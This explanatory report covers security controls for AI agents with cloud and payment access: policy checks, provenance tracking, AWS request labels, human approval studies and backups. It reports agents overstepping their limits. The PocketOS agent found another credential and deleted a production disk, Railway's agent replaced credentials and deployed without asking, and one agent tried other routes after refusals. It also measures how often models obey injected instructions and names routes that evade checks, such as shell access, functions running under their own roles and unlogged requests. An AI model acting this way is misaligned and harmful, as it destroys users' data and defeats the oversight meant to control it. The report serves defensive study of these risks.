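A check is useful only if models sometimes attempt unauthorized actions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of how often 27 models did so. Each model was given a task in which an injected instruction presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the task. The test environment blocked real effects, so the rates count attempts, not successful attacks.

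| Models | Mean attempt rate | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume use | 60.3% | GPT-4o mini 100%, GLM-4.5-Air 100%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 98% |
| 15 flagship models | 18.9% | GLM-5.2 8.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0% |

The flagships attempted unauthorized actions less than a third as often, which supports the idea that better models reduce the danger. One of them made no attempts. But the study reports high rates for some flagships, so a buyer cannot rely on a model's price or reputation. The study gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Newer models now outperform several of those tested, and the latest ones may do better.

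A low rate can also depend on how the attacker words the instruction. In a separate experiment, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as part of the user's task. Mistral Large's attempt rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 28.3% to 100%. But for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model based on Llama 3.1, the rate in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%, perhaps because the model had trouble with the test's format. All of these tests used one researcher's scenarios and a single exchange with the model, while a real attacker could try many wordings.

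A simple product shows how the model and the check work together:

Unauthorized actions = injected instructions × attempt rate × share of attempts the check allows

Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 injected instructions. At the average rates above, a flagship model with no check would carry out 189 unauthorized actions. A cheaper model with a check that lets through 1% of attempts (an invented figure) would carry out about 6, and a flagship with the same check about 2. The check matters more than the choice of model in this example, though a company would benefit from using both the check and a flagship model.

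A stronger reason to keep the check does not depend on attack rates. When the analyst asks for a file from a third bucket, nobody is trying to trick the model. The request is ordinary, and it is improper only because the analyst lacks permission to read that bucket. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof implies that even a more capable model cannot tell this from the request alone. Other software could give the model a list of the analyst's permissions, but that software could also check the request against the list directly, and would do so the same way every time.

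Better models should therefore attempt fewer actions that the outside check has to refuse, especially actions prompted by injected instructions. Actions whose legitimacy depends on who is asking will still need to be checked.

### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. It runs through these steps for each proposed call:

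1. It refuses the call if the tool is not listed in the policy.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values. For example, a payout may go only to an account that the merchant has verified.
3. For payments and refunds, it requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
4. For actions that need protection against repetition, it requires a key that lets the payment service recognize a duplicate request.
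5. It allows the call only if it passes every step. Any error in the process counts as a refusal.

The operator writes the policy, and nothing in it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, text that causes the model to pay an attacker's account could also cause it to add that account to the list of allowed accounts. This requirement conflicts with designs like Noyan's, in which a language model predicts the permissions for each task.

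In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared calls, with variations such as altered names, wrong data types and unusual amounts. An earlier version had accepted an amount that was not a valid number, and these tests helped find the error. In another test, GLM-5.2 acted as an attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate allowed none. The other 11 rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate also refused all ten unauthorized payouts attempted by an agent running Latam-GPT.

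Because ScopeGate follows fixed rules, these results mainly show that it compares values correctly, and they cannot show whether an operator will write the right policy. The published procedure allows any value for an argument the operator has not restricted, so an operator who lists the permitted accounts but forgets another sensitive argument lets the agent use any value for it. The main test included only ten legitimate calls, all of which ScopeGate allowed, so there is little evidence about how often it would block legitimate work.

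The procedure's more important limitation for privilege amplification is that its published steps don't check who made the request, even though Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorization as depending on the principal and the session. If ScopeGate's policy let the shared agent read all 40 buckets, the analyst could still use the agent to read the 38 they can't read directly. To prevent this, the operator would need a separate policy for each requester, or a step that looks up the requester's own permissions.

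### From payments to cloud administration

ScopeGate's tests covered payments, not cloud administration. Payments suit this kind of check because it only has to compare an account number with a list and an amount with a limit. Some cloud operations are just as simple to check. For example, a policy could list the functions the shared agent may update and leave out the staff-account function. This would keep the agent from taking over the account, provided every update went through the check.

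Other operations are harder to judge. When an agent updates a function, one of the arguments is a program, and a list of permitted values cannot show what a new program will do. The consequences also depend on the role attached to the function, so the policy has to account for what the agent can reach through that role. Whether a deletion is safe may depend on how the resource is being used at that moment.

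*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system for AWS that checks conditions of this last kind. When an agent proposes to shut down a virtual server, the system checks the server's traffic, owner, protection tags and dependencies. If it approves, it creates permission for only that action on that server, valid for five minutes and only if the server is not receiving traffic. It checks conditions like traffic immediately before sending the request to AWS. A similar check might have stopped the PocketOS deletion by showing that the production system was using the disk.

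*OpenKedge* (2026) presents a related system that intercepts an agent's requests to AWS, turns them into proposals, and evaluates them against the current state of the infrastructure. For each approved proposal, it issues a short-lived credential limited to that change. In both systems, the agent gets the credential it needs only after the check, so it can't bypass the check unless it finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

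*AgentCap* (2026) adds a check on where an argument came from. Its policy can allow a payment that the user requested but refuse one whose recipient appears only in a document the agent read. If the same rule worked for cloud resources, it could stop the attack on the engineer's session. The engineer asked for a summary and never mentioned the staff-account function, so its name could have come only from the stranger's text. *AgentCap* also asks the agent to declare what each call is for, but this is weak evidence by itself because a manipulated agent can declare a false purpose.

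Even if a check's software is proven correct, its policy may be incomplete. *Agenra* (2026) describes a program whose core has machine-checked proofs but which cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time, while a cloud agent may run many operations at once.

### Rules about where information came from

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues proposed SEAgent, a different kind of check that tracks information as it moves between agents and tools. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and programs cannot change them.

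An administrator first assigns attributes to the parts of the system. A tool's attributes describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Agents and document databases get similar attributes. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who has sent information to whom. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules, then allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

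For example, suppose an unverified web-browsing agent sends a message that leads a trusted smart-lock agent to try to open the front door. The smart-lock agent has permission to open it, and the call's arguments are fine. But SEAgent blocks the call because the graph contains a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, which one of the rules prohibits.

Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests. Two protect against hostile text in tool results, one against hostile text in document databases, and one against unverified agents and confused deputies.

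| Test | Unprotected agent | With SEAgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks through tool results | 7% to 46% succeed, depending on the type of harm | 0% succeed |
| Attacks through retrieved documents | 50% to 80% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Attacks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work | 39% succeed | 0% succeed |
| Legitimate tasks using one or two tools | Not applicable | 0% wrongly blocked |
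| Legitimate tasks using three or more tools | Not applicable | 5% wrongly blocked |

The protection did not consistently reduce the quality of the agent's work. The share of correct tool calls rose from 70% to 75% on tasks with one tool, fell from 79% to 71% with two, and rose from 63% to 68% with three or more. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

SEAgent's zero attack success rates depend on correct attributes for sources and tools. If SEAgent blocks every sensitive action that follows untrusted text, attacks that use such text to trigger those actions will fail by design, as long as someone has identified the untrusted sources and sensitive tools. In these tests, a language model assigned the attributes and people corrected them. The attack from one agent on another was tested only in a case study.

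SEAgent's rules could block much more legitimate work for a cloud agent. Both legitimate tasks that SEAgent blocked involved reading Wikipedia and then recording health data or making an appointment. A coding agent routinely reads web pages, documentation and other people's code before it changes anything, so the same rules might block much of its normal work. Ji and colleagues suggest marking Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent those two errors but would also let some hostile text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. One of their sets of tasks is called the AWS benchmark, but it consists of simulated travel and mortgage services, and they turned off the rules for it.

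SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, whereas ScopeGate refuses any tool that its policy does not list. This default makes SEAgent easier to add to an existing system, but a forgotten rule leaves an action open. SEAgent rates tools, agents and databases but not users' permissions, so it would probably allow the analyst's direct request for a third bucket. It is better suited to stopping outsiders than to stopping the agent's own users from amplifying their privileges.

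### How AWS labels agents' requests

AWS can check requests in the cloud, using labels that its managed MCP servers add to them. It designed the labels so that customers can write separate rules for agents and people who use the same role.

One of AWS's sample policies has two parts. One allows reading files and listing buckets, and the other denies deleting files or buckets when the request carries the label for managed MCP servers. Suppose a developer whose other policies allow deletion asks an agent to clear out old test files:

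1. The agent sends a deletion request to the AWS MCP Server, using the developer's credentials.
2. The server adds the labels and forwards the request to the storage service.
3. AWS finds that the developer's other policies allow the deletion, but that the sample policy denies it because of the label.
4. A denial overrides every permission, so AWS refuses the request.

If the developer then deletes the files by hand, the request doesn't have that label, so the denial does not apply and the developer's other policies allow the deletion. A central team can use the same condition in an organization-wide permission ceiling. AWS gives an example that blocks every action through its MCP servers.

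This rule can protect files from an agent's mistake or from injected text without taking any permission away from the developer. But because the rule depends on how a request reaches AWS and not on who asked for it, AWS also refuses deletions that the developer explicitly asked the agent to make.

### Requests without a label

The rule does not cover every route to the files.

| How the deletion happens | Whose permissions apply | Label | Does the rule stop it? |
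| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer deletes the files by hand | The developer's | No | No, as intended |
| The agent uses a managed MCP server | The developer's | Yes | Yes |
| The agent uses a shell | The developer's | No | No |
| The agent starts a function that deletes the files | The function's | Apparently not | Apparently not |

Shell requests carry no label. For these, AWS recommends removing shell access from agents that do not need it and narrowing the role itself, because the role's limits apply however a request is made.

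AWS's documentation does not directly cover what happens when an agent starts a function, but its definitions imply that the function's own requests have no label. The managed MCP servers pass requests on through forward access sessions. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that a service using this method passes on the caller's identity, permissions and session attributes. For example, when someone downloads an encrypted file, the storage service sends a decryption request to the encryption service, and both services check that person's permissions.

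A function works differently because it acts under its own role. In its reference for policy conditions, AWS says the MCP labels are present when an MCP server uses a principal's credentials to make a request. A request that a function later makes under its own role does not fit that description. AWS also says that an older set of labels, which list the services a request passed through, is absent when a service uses its own role. The MCP labels may not behave the same way, so customers should test this before relying on it.

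The request that starts or updates the function does carry the labels if it goes through a managed MCP server. A customer can therefore add a rule that stops agents from starting or updating functions with powerful roles. The customer needs to know which functions have those roles to write the rule.

A policy can also require a label instead of denying requests that have one. One of AWS's example policies allows operations on Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software in containers) only through the Kubernetes service's MCP server, so it gives no permission to requests from a shell. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default, but developers using the same role cannot perform the operations by hand unless another policy allows them.

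### What the logs record

Companies can use logs to investigate harmful actions they failed to prevent. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records requests to the account, and investigators can use the labels to search for those that came through a managed MCP server. The sample record that AWS publishes contains some of the information an investigator would need, but not all of it.

| Question | Answer in the log record |
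| --- | --- |
| Which role and session made the request? | Recorded |
| Which operation was it? | Recorded |
| Did it come through a managed MCP server? | Recorded, with the server's name |
| Which computer and program did it start from? | Not shown, because the server's name fills those fields |
| What did the user ask the agent to do? | Not recorded |
| Did text from an outsider influence the agent? | Not recorded |

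Requests from a shell appear without the MCP server's name, so a search for that name will miss them. Requests that the MCP servers forward may not be logged at all, because customers have to turn on logging for them.

When customers run their own MCP servers, the tags that identify an agent appear in the record of the server assuming a role, not in the records of its later actions. An investigator has to match these records by session name, which works best if each session has a unique name. AWS's sample code uses the same name every time, so two sessions running at once could be hard to tell apart.

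Cloud logs also omit calls that a check like ScopeGate refused, because those calls never reached the cloud. Refused calls can be an early warning that someone is trying to manipulate an agent, so the check needs its own log. *OpenKedge* keeps a record that connects each proposed change with the information available at the time, the policy decision and the result. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* matches its own records with CloudTrail's. These records can show why the software allowed an action, but they are less reliable about why the agent proposed it, since an agent's stated reason may be as misleading as the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

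Saltzer and Schroeder noted that computer systems rarely used reliable records in place of stronger protection, because an intruder who gets past the protection may also be able to erase the evidence. An agent that can reach the whole account poses the same risk, since its access may include the log settings. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the logs in a separate account that the agent cannot reach.

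AWS also recommends alarms for sensitive operations such as deletions and permission changes. An alarm can help an operator stop a long series of harmful actions, but the PocketOS deletion took only one request, so an alarm would have sounded after the database was gone.

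## Approving and reversing destructive actions

Even when a single request can delete a database, approval lets a person decide whether the deletion happens, and reversibility limits the loss if it does. Neither safeguard changes the agent's permissions, so an agent that has to ask before deleting a database can still delete it by any route that does not trigger an approval request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant refused several permission requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

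### Who gives the approval

The software around the agent usually pauses before a risky action and asks the user to approve it. This protects the user from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders. For example, if a stranger's text leads the agent to propose updating the staff-account function during the engineer's session, the engineer can refuse.

Asking the requester to confirm an action does not stop a requester who lacks permission for it. Suppose the analyst asks the shared agent for a file from a third bucket, which the analyst has no permission to read, and the agent asks the analyst to confirm. The analyst wants the file and says yes. The analyst can still cause all the same actions as before, with one more click for each.

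Approval limits amplification only if the approver has the right to grant the action. Two analysts who approve each other's requests would both still gain access to the other 38 buckets. But if the owner of the payroll bucket approves an analyst's read, someone entitled to grant the extra access has chosen to do so, as with the help desk.

Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs systems on Azure, separates requesting a change from approving it. In an example from Microsoft, a junior engineer whose role allows requests but not approvals asks the agent to fix a faulty setting. The agent drafts a plan, an administrator approves it, and the agent makes the change under its own identity. The engineer's role also allows diagnostics, which the agent runs under its own identity too, so an engineer might learn things about a system that they could not inspect directly.

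GitHub has a similar rule for code written by Copilot, its coding agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the developer whom Copilot asks for a review does not count, and another reviewer has to approve. That reviewer may no longer be a person, because repositories can now count an approval from Copilot's own code reviewer toward the required number, although this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

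### Proposing a change and applying it

Users can more easily check a change before approving it if the agent first writes it out in full. Abdelwahab explains that Railway users can collect changes to a project, compare them with the current state, discard some, and apply the rest together.

How well an approval step restrains an agent depends on the agent's credentials. In Microsoft's example, the agent's identity already has permission to make the change, and only the agent's own service makes it wait for approval. A customer can instead give the agent read-only access. The agent then has to borrow an administrator's permissions for each change, which Microsoft lets only administrators authorize. If it skipped the approval step, it would not have permission to make the change.

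The change that runs must also be the one the reviewer saw. GitHub cancels an approval by Copilot if new code arrives afterward. When Copilot submits code, GitHub also holds back the repository's automated workflows until a person approves them, because workflows can have access to secrets. This blocks the route through the pipeline described earlier, unless the repository's owner turns the protection off.

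### How often people notice harmful requests

Goel rates human approval as the defense with the "highest security for sensitive operations", but warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. The rating is his judgment, since his experiment tested only automatic defenses. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people review these prompts.

| Study | Who was checking | Harmful items among those checked | Share caught |
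| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Yan, everyday tasks | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 20 volunteers | Half of the requests | 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects in code | 36 programmers | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with obvious defects | 39% |

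The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each tester's session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the check the default in its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

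*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action individually, 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, although their task did not call for the deletion. Another group could set rules in advance to allow or forbid whole categories of action, but they mostly chose to be asked each time. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

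People caught the smallest share of dangerous requests in Anthropic's study, where such requests were rarest. Dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary work, so the other studies may overstate how well people catch them. But the studies also differed in their tasks, stakes and wording, any of which could explain the gap.

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only the earlier steps show that the file contains what the user prohibited.

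Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact arguments. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered the rate to 32.5%. Presenting the same facts as a statement of the consequence lowered it to 24.2%, although this last drop could be due to chance. However, with the better prompts, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. By the same logic, a prompt about the staff-account function should state that its role can edit permissions, because a reviewer could learn little from the function's name alone.

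Reviewers also have trouble telling when they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to check an agent's code, some of which had defects that the visible tests did not reveal. In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmers failed to fix such a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The programmers spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded.

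In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. Warning developers about incidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

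### Whether a person is the strongest safeguard

Approval can become less effective when reviewers are asked to approve more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second has more oversight but a worse outcome.

Anthropic's figures show how a developer who gets fewer approval prompts could catch more dangerous requests but still miss most of them. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests in a session, 10 of them dangerous and evenly spread. A developer who has to approve all 500, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 and 5% after that, will catch 0.6 of the 10 on average (1 × 0.17 + 9 × 0.05). If a filter instead picks out 20 requests for approval, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the developer will catch about 1.4 (8 × 0.17), even though they never see the other 2.

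Human review does not seem to be the strongest safeguard for routine approval requests. OpenAI's coding agent has an optional mode in which a separate agent reviews these requests instead of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

The claim is more plausible for a few important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A reviewer may know something that isn't written in any policy, such as that a database that looks idle holds next month's bookings. But none of these experiments had an independent expert review a change to a cloud account, so the reliability of such reviews is still unknown.

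### What Railway and Amazon changed

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours but immediately erased those deleted through its API. API deletions now have the same grace period, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. A customer can therefore recover the data if someone notices the loss in time, even if nobody recognized the request as dangerous beforehand. PocketOS knew about its loss by the next day.

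A grace period for deletions does not help when an agent overwrites something. *Incident Report*, a post by murphycrews on Railway's forum, describes a support session in which Railway's agent wrongly concluded that a storage bucket was missing. The agent created a new one, replaced the user's working credentials and deployed the result without asking, then asked the user for the original credentials. Abdelwahab had written that this agent stages all destructive operations for review. If the post is accurate, either the staging failed or Railway did not class the overwrite as destructive.

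Railway also offers agents a safer way to log in through its MCP server, which gives them short-lived tokens for the workspaces and projects the user selects. No token has to be stored in a file where an agent might find it, but older tokens on developers' machines are not removed. Abdelwahab adds that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This is an overstatement, since an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

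After the Kiro outage, Amazon reported "numerous safeguards" but named only mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review involves a second person, whereas Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer already running it. Amazon did not say whether the reviewer checks each change or only the access. If the reviewer checks only the access, an agent could still delete an environment once the engineer has it.

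The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. The reported rule is therefore weak evidence that Amazon treats such changes as riskier. According to Amazon, only one of the retail outages under discussion involved an AI tool. In that case, Amazon says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so having a person between the AI and the action did not prevent the mistake.

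### Harm that remains after a reversal

Reversal works best on deletions and much less well on other actions.

| Action | What a reversal can restore | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting a disk | The disk, during the grace period | The interruption |
| Deleting database rows | The data as of the last backup | The loss of later changes |
| Replacing a function's code | The earlier code | Whatever the new code did under the function's role |
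| Granting a permission | The earlier policy | Users and keys created with the permission |
| Copying a credential | Nothing, though revoking it stops further use | Whatever someone has already done with it |
| Disclosing a file | Nothing | The copy |

On Anthropic's scale for rating harm, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 out of 10, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

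An administrator can revoke a permission in seconds, but revoking it does not undo actions already taken with it. The intruder of November 2025 used administrative access to create a new administrator. Revoking that access would have left the new user in place. Investigators have to find everything the agent or intruder created with a permission.

This limits how much reversibility can do about privilege amplification. Of the 50 actions the analyst gains directly through the shared agent, 38 are reads, which can't be undone once the analyst has seen the data. Preventing those reads requires a check or an approval beforehand.

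### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if no chain of permitted steps lets the agent destroy it. Even if an administrator removes the shared agent's permission to delete backups, the agent can give itself that permission again through the staff-account function, so every backup in the account is exposed.

The company therefore needs to keep backups in a separate account that nobody can control from the production account. If a production role can delete backups, an agent that obtains the role can delete them too. It is safer to let that role only add new copies, or to have a program in the backup account fetch them. The production account also must not be able to delete the encryption keys, since an encrypted backup is useless without its key.

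A report in the AI Incident Database criticizes Railway for keeping snapshots where one event could destroy both them and the original data. Railway's separate disaster backups, kept at another site, did not have this weakness.

The age of the copies determines how much a company loses. With a daily backup outside the agent's reach, a company loses at most about a day of changes to a deletion, while the latest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. A company also needs to keep several older versions, because an automatic backup will copy damaged data too. The agent should not be able to read the backups either, because the analyst could then use it to get the payroll data from them.
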